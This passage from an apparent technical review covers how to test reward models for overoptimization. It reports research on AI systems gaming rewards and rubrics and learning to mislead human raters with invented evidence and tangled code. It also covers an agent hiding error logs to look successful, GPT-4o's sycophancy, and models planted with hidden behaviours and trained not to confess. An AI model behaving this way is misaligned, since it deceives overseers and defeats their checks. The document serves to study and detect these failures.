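| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The reward model in the last row was about as good as SWE-RM at selection, but the agent trained with it did far worse on all four benchmarks. Shum and colleagues attribute this to its weaker separation of successes from failures and its poor calibration. Because it was worse in both respects, as scorer B was, the experiments can't show which mattered more. Weak separation seems the more likely cause, since it can reverse the direction of an update, as in the example above. The researchers could have isolated the effect of calibration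 by stretching or squeezing a good scorer's outputs without changing their order, then training with them.

### What to measure before training

A developer with a few candidate reward models can take these measurements before paying for a full training run. The sample sizes and normalization method follow Razin and colleagues.

1. Choose about 500 prompts at random from those that training will use. Benchmark prompts are a poor substitute.
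2. Sample ten answers to each prompt from the starting policy, with the same temperature and length limit as in training. Score the same 5,000 answers with every candidate.
3. For each candidate, subtract its mean score over all 5,000 answers and divide by the standard deviation. Normalizing each prompt separately would erase the differences in spread that the test is meant to find.
4. Calculate the variance within each prompt and record the average. Ten answers give only a rough estimate for one prompt, but the errors largely cancel out over 500. Record the share of prompts with almost no variance as well, because an average can hide a reward model that is flat on half of them.
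5. Have raters compare two of the sampled answers for each prompt, and record each candidate's accuracy on these pairs. With 500 labels, the margin of error is about 4 points. Accuracy on existing pairs from other models belongs in the record too, since a large gap between the two figures is a warning.
6. Calculate harm-aware accuracy from the same labels and average scores, which costs nothing extra.
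7. If training will use the score as a probability of success, record the calibration error and the AUC. For unbounded scores, calibration is less informative.

Raters are the main expense, unless an answer key can supply the labels.

The figures are most useful for rejecting candidates. A policy will train slowly on a reward model with very low variance, and training on one with low on-policy accuracy may raise little except the reward model's own score. When all the candidates have plenty of variance, there is no reason to pick the one with the most, as the results for RM-Gemma-2B show. The measurements describe only the starting policy. As training changes what the policy writes, a developer can repeat them by sampling from saved checkpoints and labeling the new answers.

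## Optimizing against the reward model and watching an independent measure

A developer can stress-test a reward model by raising the optimization pressure in steps and recording, at each step, both the reward-model score and a second measure of quality that played no part in the optimization. This test shows what happens once optimization has pushed the policy towards the answers that the reward model scores highest, which measurements on the starting policy can't show. The second measure can be an answer key, fresh human judgments or another reward model. If the score keeps rising while the second measure stalls or falls, the developer has found overoptimization.

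### Drawing a best-of-N curve

Best-of-N selection is the cheapest way to apply pressure, because it needs no training and a single number controls it. The tester samples a pool of answers to each prompt, scores them all once, and works out which answer the reward model would pick from 1, 2, 4 or more of them. The usual horizontal axis is the KL divergence from the original policy, which for best-of-N has a simple formula:

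$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8.

| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1,024 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 10.0 |

One pool of K answers is enough to draw the curve up to N = K. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, sort the answers from lowest to highest score. If the tester draws N of them at random, the answer in position j wins with probability

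$$\binom{j-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{K}{N},$$

and the average quality of the winner follows from these weights. Suppose the pool holds four answers to the tenant's question about the notice period. From lowest to highest score, they are wrong, wrong, right and wrong. The winner is right 25% of the time for N = 1, 33% for N = 2, 25% for N = 3, and never for N = 4, although its average score rises at every step.

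This method needs a quality label for every answer in the pool, which is easy to get with an answer key. With human raters, labeling only the highest-reward answers at a few values of N is cheaper.

Developers can draw the same plot for a training run by testing saved checkpoints. But they shouldn't compare it with a best-of-N curve at equal KL divergence, because training usually moves the policy much further for the same gain in quality.

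### Gaps, plateaus and downturns

A gap between the curves means the reward-model score has risen more than quality. The size of the gap is meaningful only if both measures use the same scale, so a tester who plots reward-model scores beside the percentage of correct answers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Some gap is normal even for a good reward model, because selection favours answers whose scores happen to be too high.

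If quality stops improving as optimization pressure increases, the reward model may be unable to tell the best answers apart, the pool may contain nothing better, or the independent measure may have reached its ceiling. The tester can check the last two explanations by calculating how a perfect selector would have done on the same pool.

A downturn in the independent measure means that the highest-scoring answers are worse than those scoring slightly lower. During training, it can also come from an unstable algorithm, so a best-of-N curve for the same reward model helps identify the cause. *Better Call Reward*, a 2026 study of legal reasoning models, reports a clear case. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by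 43 points, and the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Average scores can hide the start of such a decline. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that averages miss disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which influence training the most, so it compares full score distributions instead.

### The original experiments

The best-known curves of this kind come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people label enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored the resulting answers.

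With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. Both values differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score reaches 0.99 at N = 16 and 1.08 at N = 32, peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 at N = 60,000. A tester who stopped at N = 32 would see only improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

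Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

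Their experiments leave out any difference between the labels and what people want. The choice of simulated truth also affects the curves. When Wen and colleagues used a reward model trained on clean labels as the truth, the true score hardly fell under best-of-N selection. When they used one trained on data with 15% of the labels swapped, the score fell noticeably for nearly every substitute reward model.

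### Later tests with answer keys

Gui and colleagues replaced the simulated truth with automatic checks of correctness. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 combinations, using the pools of 32 answers per prompt from Preference Proxy Evaluations. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all involving one set of coding problems. Choosing the top-scoring of N answers with Eurus-RM-7B raised the share of correct programs at N = 2, but by N = 32 the share had fallen 5.9 percentage points from that peak. Choosing with Starling-7B or InternLM2-7B lowered the share from the start, and at N = 32 it was about 17 points lower than with a random choice.

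Overoptimization was therefore rare in these pools, but selecting from only 32 answers is weak optimization. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested. They also found that ordinary ranking accuracy on the same pools was about as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting N would help.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, condense the two curves into one number. If f is the curve for true quality, g is the curve for the reward-model score, and k is the end of the tested range, the degree of overoptimization is

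$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

γ is 0 when the curves coincide. Because it measures the gap between them, it can be large even without a downturn in true quality. In the example above, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, suppose the reward-model score rises linearly with a slope of 1. Up to N = 1,024, γ is 0.48, although true quality has not yet started to fall.

The researchers measured γ for 14 published reward models on 500 maths problems. Reward models with a lower γ generally gave better results in both best-of-64 selection and PPO training. Where γ and the best-of-64 results come from the same problems, part of the relationship is automatic, because the curve used to calculate γ includes N = 64. The results for PPO and for a separate set of Chinese exam questions are better evidence of the relationship.

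Measuring γ took over 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for an accuracy test that tracked it but needed fewer scores. They compared 16 designs using r², the square of the Pearson correlation. A design like RewardBench's maths section, with human-written correct solutions and wrong ones from an unaligned GPT-4, had an r² of only 0.03 for one of the policies. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so the two kinds of answer were easy to tell apart by style. The best design, with an r² of 0.94, took three correct and three wrong answers from various models and required every correct answer to outscore every wrong one.

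They nevertheless warn against making γ the goal. One design tracked γ with an r² close to 0.9, but its r² with PPO results was only 0.74, compared with over 0.83 for another design. With 14 reward models, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The warning is still sensible, because γ depends on the policy, the prompts and the optimization method, and a benchmark tuned to match it may work only in that setting.

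### If the errors were random

In the simplest theory, the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If quality has variance V and the noise has variance W, the real share of an apparent gain is V/(V+W). This share can be calculated from pairwise accuracy. A reward model ranks two answers correctly when the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in their quality. The correlation between these differences is the square root of the real share, and two normal variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Together, these relationships give the noise formula from Wen and colleagues' equations, by which half of the gain is real at 75% accuracy and nine tenths at 90%.

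The loss compared with a perfect reward model is smaller than these figures suggest. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, a perfect reward model choosing from 16 answers would gain 1.77 on average. A reward model with 75% accuracy picks an answer that scores 2.50 above average, on average, but whose quality is 1.25 above average. That is half of the apparent gain but 71% of what a perfect model would achieve.

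In this theory, more optimization never reduces quality, so Gao and colleagues looked for other causes of the declines they saw. They used a classification of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In regressional Goodhart, optimization selects noise along with quality. In extremal Goodhart, it reaches answers unlike the training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. Gao and colleagues think this explains most of the decline. In causal Goodhart, a feature such as length accompanies quality without producing it. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the score, which Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do.

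### Heavy-tailed and systematic errors

The shape of the errors determines what an extreme score means. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. To reach the same score, a bad answer needs an error one point larger than a good one does. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is good, for three common error distributions:

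| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an extra point of error becomes less and less likely as the score rises. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, each extra point makes the error less likely by the same factor. With heavy-tailed errors, here drawn from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a huge score provides almost no information about quality.

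Gui and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally when quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As N grows, quality approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the starting average with heavy-tailed ones. In some of their simulations with heavy-tailed errors, quality had not yet started to decline at N = 512, the largest value they tested.

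Even normally distributed errors can make quality fall as optimization increases if the errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones, because bad answers then get most of the extreme scores. In simulations of this case, selecting answers by reward score could do worse than choosing at random. One simulated reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but quality still fell under stronger optimization.

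A KL penalty may not help when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original policy writes a certain worthless answer one time in a billion, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points above average. If the trained policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by 10. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.15, less than that of best-of-2 selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors allow policies with arbitrarily high reward, almost no KL divergence and no real improvement in quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, this does not happen, and weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit in the paper's model.

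Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one of them a Starling 7B model, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They add that independence probably fails in practice. A Starling 7B model did harm on Gui and colleagues' coding problems, so light tails are not enough to make a reward model safe to optimize.

Systematic errors can do the same damage without any extreme scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score answers containing apologies highly. Suppose one answer in 50 contains an apology, apologies are unrelated to quality, and the reward model always ranks answers with an apology above those without one. If it makes no other mistakes, it ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, and the noise formula implies that more than 99% of any gain is real. Yet the winner contains an apology 8% of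 the time with best-of-4 and 73% with best-of-64.

### Low test error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Average error weights each answer by its frequency in the data. If a reward model overrates a terrible answer by 10 points, and that answer appears once in 100,000 test answers, the mistake adds only 0.0001 to the average error, but a policy that learns to write that answer every time will still be terrible. The same can happen on held-out data, because any average error above zero leaves room for a large mistake on a sufficiently rare answer. A tester could rule this out by checking every possible answer if there were only a few, but a language model can write far too many.

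Some researchers instead measure the distance between the learned reward function and the true one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Doubling every score creates a large difference without changing which policies are better. Two reward functions that give tiny scores with opposite signs differ little, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

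EPIC, a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first removes certain differences that do not affect the ranking of policies. It then calculates

$$\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2},$$

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two adjusted functions. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.32 for 0.8, and 1 for −1. In the paper's experiments, reward functions closer to the truth produced better policies, even in environments not used to measure the distance. Skalse and colleagues showed that EPIC does not limit worst-case regret as they define it. Their STARC distances standardize the two functions more thoroughly and give both an upper and a lower bound on that regret, although the proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

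Both methods require the true reward function as an input. A researcher using a simulated ground truth has this function, but a developer who wants to know what tenants value in an answer does not. The distance between two learned reward models can show that they differ, but not which is closer to what people want.

### Training against a rubric

Rubric-based training rewards a policy for meeting a list of written criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested this method on medical and science questions. A language model called the verifier decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. An independent panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3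 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded answers against the same rubrics.

At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly accepted since the previous one and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. They call this the exploitation rate.

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

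The trend in false new credits is more informative than their level, because random verifier mistakes would produce some even if the policy exploited nothing. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

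The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required claim without stating it, or merely discussed the right topic.

Using a stronger verifier did not fix flaws in the rubric itself. The researchers asked the panel models to compare the original model to the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

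A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% concerned correctness or things to avoid. A policy can therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. The judges' dislike of long answers may have influenced their other ratings, but incorrect claims, which were counted separately, also increased during training. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link to rubric weights as a correlation and have not yet tested it by changing the weights.

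They also propose a diagnostic that needs no verifier, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers per prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy is to write those answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average log-probability without the rubric} - \text{average log-probability with it}.$$

Both averages are per token. If they are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak verifiers, the gap therefore signaled when to stop training, which the training reward never did. But it can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the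 rubric used in training. With the strong medical verifier, the gap kept improving to the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Choosing an independent measure

A second measure is useful only if it does not share the fault that the policy exploits. In the Scale study, the panel could catch the verifier's mistakes but not the rubric's omissions, because it used the same rubric. HealthBench uses different criteria, written by physicians, but about three-quarters of their weight also goes to including something. This may be why the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving on HealthBench while judges without a rubric preferred the original. Those judges avoid the rubric's faults, but they may share some preferences with the verifiers, since both are language models.

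Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing a measure with different origins. A second reward model built on the same base model, or trained on the same raters' choices, is a poor choice because it may have inherited the same preferences. An answer key is better where one exists, but a key that covers only a contract's notice period would not reveal that an answer had also invented a clause. To catch such errors, developers need people who read the whole contract, have enough time, and don't know which checkpoint wrote each answer or how it scored.

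Planting a known fault in the reward can show whether the independent measure works. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to a verifier so that researchers can study how a policy exploits them. A developer could similarly add a bonus for apologies to the reward, train a small policy on it, and check whether the independent measure falls. If it doesn't, a flat or rising curve in the real test is weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward model.

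The measure also has to be precise enough to detect a decline. With 500 prompts and a right-or-wrong label, a drop of 2 points could be noise. Using the same prompts at every step and comparing the results prompt by prompt makes smaller changes easier to detect.

A developer who uses the measure to choose the best N or checkpoint can overfit it. To address this, Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. Compared with always selecting from 32 answers, the limit raised accuracy by less than 1 point on average across all 65 combinations, but by about 9 points in the six where the top scores were misleading.

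## Gathering evidence about goals that raters cannot check

A preference label records which answer looked better to someone with limited time and skill. When a goal is hard to check, a reward model can reproduce those labels accurately, give the policy's own answers clearly different scores, and train a policy that new raters prefer, even if the policy gets no closer to the goal. The earlier tests can all fail to detect this if they rely on judgments with the same weakness as the training labels. In the tenant's case, raters who stop reading at page two will approve of "two months" before, during and after training.

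### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this gap on two tasks where they knew the right answers but raters had trouble checking them. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 raters could see the passage but had only three minutes, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read it in full. In the coding task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. A much larger set of tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program was actually correct.

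The researchers trained small language models with PPO on rewards meant to resemble human judgment. For reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's evaluations of arguments for such questions. For coding, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

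| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Coding, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. A developer who tracked training with fresh judgments from such raters would have seen their ratings rise along with the reward and concluded that training was working.

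The reward seems to have caused the result, because models trained on true correctness instead improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often. Laziness doesn't explain it. Raters used the full three minutes on both reading models, and spent slightly longer on the trained coding model's programs than on the original's. They also didn't know which model had produced each output.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence than the original model, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that raters could check only by running tests, and some of its wrong programs passed all the raters' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed the raters' tests but only 26.8% of the full tests. The original model's program failed the raters' tests, although it passed 58.3% of the full tests.

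The coding result partly follows from the experiment's design, since the researchers rewarded passing simple tests and the raters also relied on simple tests. The reading results are stronger evidence because both reward models came from human judgments. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so the experiment can't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

### Confident wording and unchecked facts

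One reason for such mistakes is that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer the same kinds of request in different tones, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a subset of about 300 answers carefully themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

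| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. With only about 60 answers per tone in the researchers' subset, chance could explain the difference between 12.5% and 24.6%, and the cautious answers were also shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But the gap between the two groups on assertive answers is far too large to be chance. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have looked them up, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, which left little incentive to do so.

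A separate group of crowdworkers gave overall quality scores, which is closer to how developers collect preferences. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68. Training a reward model on such scores would therefore push it strongly toward rewarding confidence and only weakly toward penalizing false statements.

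Later studies found similar gaps. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with experts on supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. Counting a conversation when only one crowdworker disagrees makes a high figure easier to reach, but the study extends the evidence to a quality with no answer key.

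### Feedback from partial observation

Even a careful rater with unlimited time can judge only what is visible. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when the agent sees everything and the person giving feedback sees only part. Let s be a full record of what happened, G(s) its true value to the person, and O(s) what the person observes. After seeing O(s), the person holds a belief B about what the full record might be. RLHF then learns the value that the person expects:

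$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

One example is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. If the log is empty, the user thinks the agent either skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose a success is worth 6, no attempt 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −6, and half of all attempts succeed. If the user sees an empty log and thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they value the outcome at 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6.

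| What the agent does | True average value | Value implied by the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |

Training on this feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. Even a reward model with 100% pairwise accuracy on the user's labels would teach the agent to do this. With these numbers, the agent stops hiding errors only if the user believes a hidden failure is more than two-thirds likely.

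Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better because it makes the person overestimate it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to stop the person from underestimating it. An agent might fill the log with details that the user doesn't want, because a sceptical user would take a short log to mean that the agent had done nothing. The main theorem assumes that each record always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with one that is best by true value but not by apparent value.

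Knowing exactly what the person believes would help, but it would not always be enough to determine the values. Choices reveal only the average value of the records that the person can't tell apart. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and the user thinks the two cases equally likely, values of 6 and 6 lead to the same choices as values of 100 and −88, and no amount of this kind of feedback can separate them. The researchers describe this ambiguity exactly as the set of changes to G that leave every expected value the same. In some settings, including the example with the overlong log, no such changes exist, so the feedback does determine the values.

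In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the user's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck. The proofs show that these failures follow from the assumptions, but not how often they occur in deployed systems. Real people may also be less consistent than the idealized user in the theory.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

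The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

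The standard evaluations generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Thumbs-up ratings were used in both the training reward and the A/B test, so a flaw in those ratings could easily affect both. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. Nobody had explicitly listed sycophancy as something to look for in the hands-on tests. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the positive results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

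OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on April 27, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to early trials, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

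This account comes from the company responsible and includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so it can't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. But it does show that a large developer launched a model that had passed its quantitative tests, then withdrew it within days because of behaviour that a few people had partly noticed.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies their methods to language-model benchmarks, describes construct validity as the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the core of the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Different measures of the same construct should agree (convergent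 validity), and they should agree less with measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). If a reward model is meant to score legal accuracy, its scores should agree more closely with lawyers' verdicts than with how confident the answers sound.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that a measure can cover too little of what it is meant to measure, or can respond to something else, such as fluency. OpenAI's tests had the first problem because none of them covered sycophancy. Its user ratings had the second if users gave a thumbs-up just because the model agreed with them.

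*Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats validity as an argument built up from several kinds of evidence. No single correlation settles whether a measure is valid. For a reward model, the evidence can come from experts who took no part in training, later outcomes, measures with unrelated faults, and flaws the tester has planted.

### Withholding experts from training

In a sandwiching experiment, the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early version with two hard question-answering tasks. People who questioned a language model in conversation produced good labels surprisingly often, although the method was far from perfect. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive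 Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people without software expertise who want a model to write the requirements for a product, and aims for results close to those achieved under expert supervision.

To test a reward model this way, a developer can train it on tenants' quick choices and keep housing lawyers' labels for the final test. The lawyers should judge new answers from the trained policy as well as old pairs, because the policy may have learned during training to make mistakes that tenants can't see. A developer who uses the lawyers' labels to choose among reward models will need new labels for the final test.

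The result shows whether feedback from non-experts was good enough for tasks that experts can check. Applying it to tasks that no expert can check requires assuming that the method will keep working as tasks get harder. The experts may also share some of the non-experts' preferences, such as a liking for confident prose.

### Waiting for outcomes

A tenant who asks a chatbot how much notice to give can't tell that day whether "three months" is right, but will learn something when the landlord accepts or rejects the notice. *RLHS* (2025) argues that immediate feedback depends on how the user expects a decision to turn out, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making the user more optimistic. It proposes a method in which a person or language model talks to the chatbot, makes a decision, sees a simulated outcome, and only then gives feedback. This removes the incentive to influence the user's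 expectations, but the quality of the feedback depends on how accurate the simulation is.

Real outcomes avoid that problem but depend on much besides the answer. A lenient landlord may accept two months' notice, so bad advice can turn out well. Randomly assigning tenants to policies tends to balance these other influences if the groups are large enough. Suppose 70% of tenants advised by one policy give valid notice, and a better reward model would raise this to 73%. A tester would need about 3,500 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

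Some effects also take weeks to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers measured how helpful people found the AI, whether they felt understood by other people, how open they were to being wrong, and how much they preferred AI to humans for advice. An A/B test based on thumbs-up ratings would cover only perceived helpfulness.

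A delayed outcome can still measure the wrong thing. Someone has to choose which outcomes to record and how long to wait, and a policy trained on any recorded outcome may learn to exploit it. Outcomes also don't help with mistakes that nobody ever discovers.

### Agreement between unlike measures

With three measures whose errors are unrelated, a tester can estimate how closely each tracks a construct that nobody can observe. In the simplest version of this idea, a latent factor model, every measure is a mixture of the construct and its own independent error. The correlation between two measures is then the product of their correlations with the construct. For a reward model's score S, an expert's verdict E and a delayed outcome D, the score's correlation with the construct is

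$$\rho_S=\sqrt{\frac{r_{SE}\,r_{SD}}{r_{ED}}}.$$

Suppose the score correlates at 0.40 with the expert's verdict and at 0.30 with the outcome, and the verdict and outcome correlate at 0.48. The formula gives √(0.12/0.48) = 0.5 for the score. The same method gives 0.8 for the expert's verdict and 0.6 for the outcome.

The estimate can be badly wrong if two measures share an error. Suppose the tester replaces the outcome with quick ratings from the kind of people who labelled the training data. These ratings correlate at 0.40 with the expert's verdict but at 0.70 with the reward model's score, mostly because the raters and the reward model both rate confident answers highly. The formula now gives √(0.40 × 0.70/0.40), or 0.84, although the reward model is no better than before.

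A tester can't detect this error from the correlations alone, because any three measures with plausible correlations fit the model. The tester can add a measure of the suspected influence, such as a rating of how confident the tone is, and check whether it explains the agreement. The measures can still agree because of an influence nobody has thought of, but this is less likely when the measures have different origins.

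### Planting flaws to test the tests

A tester can check a whole set of tests in the same way as a single independent measure, by planting known flaws and counting how many the tests detect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country. They planted some behaviours with example conversations and others with documents describing them, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues' 2025 work on auditing. They then trained the models not to confess.

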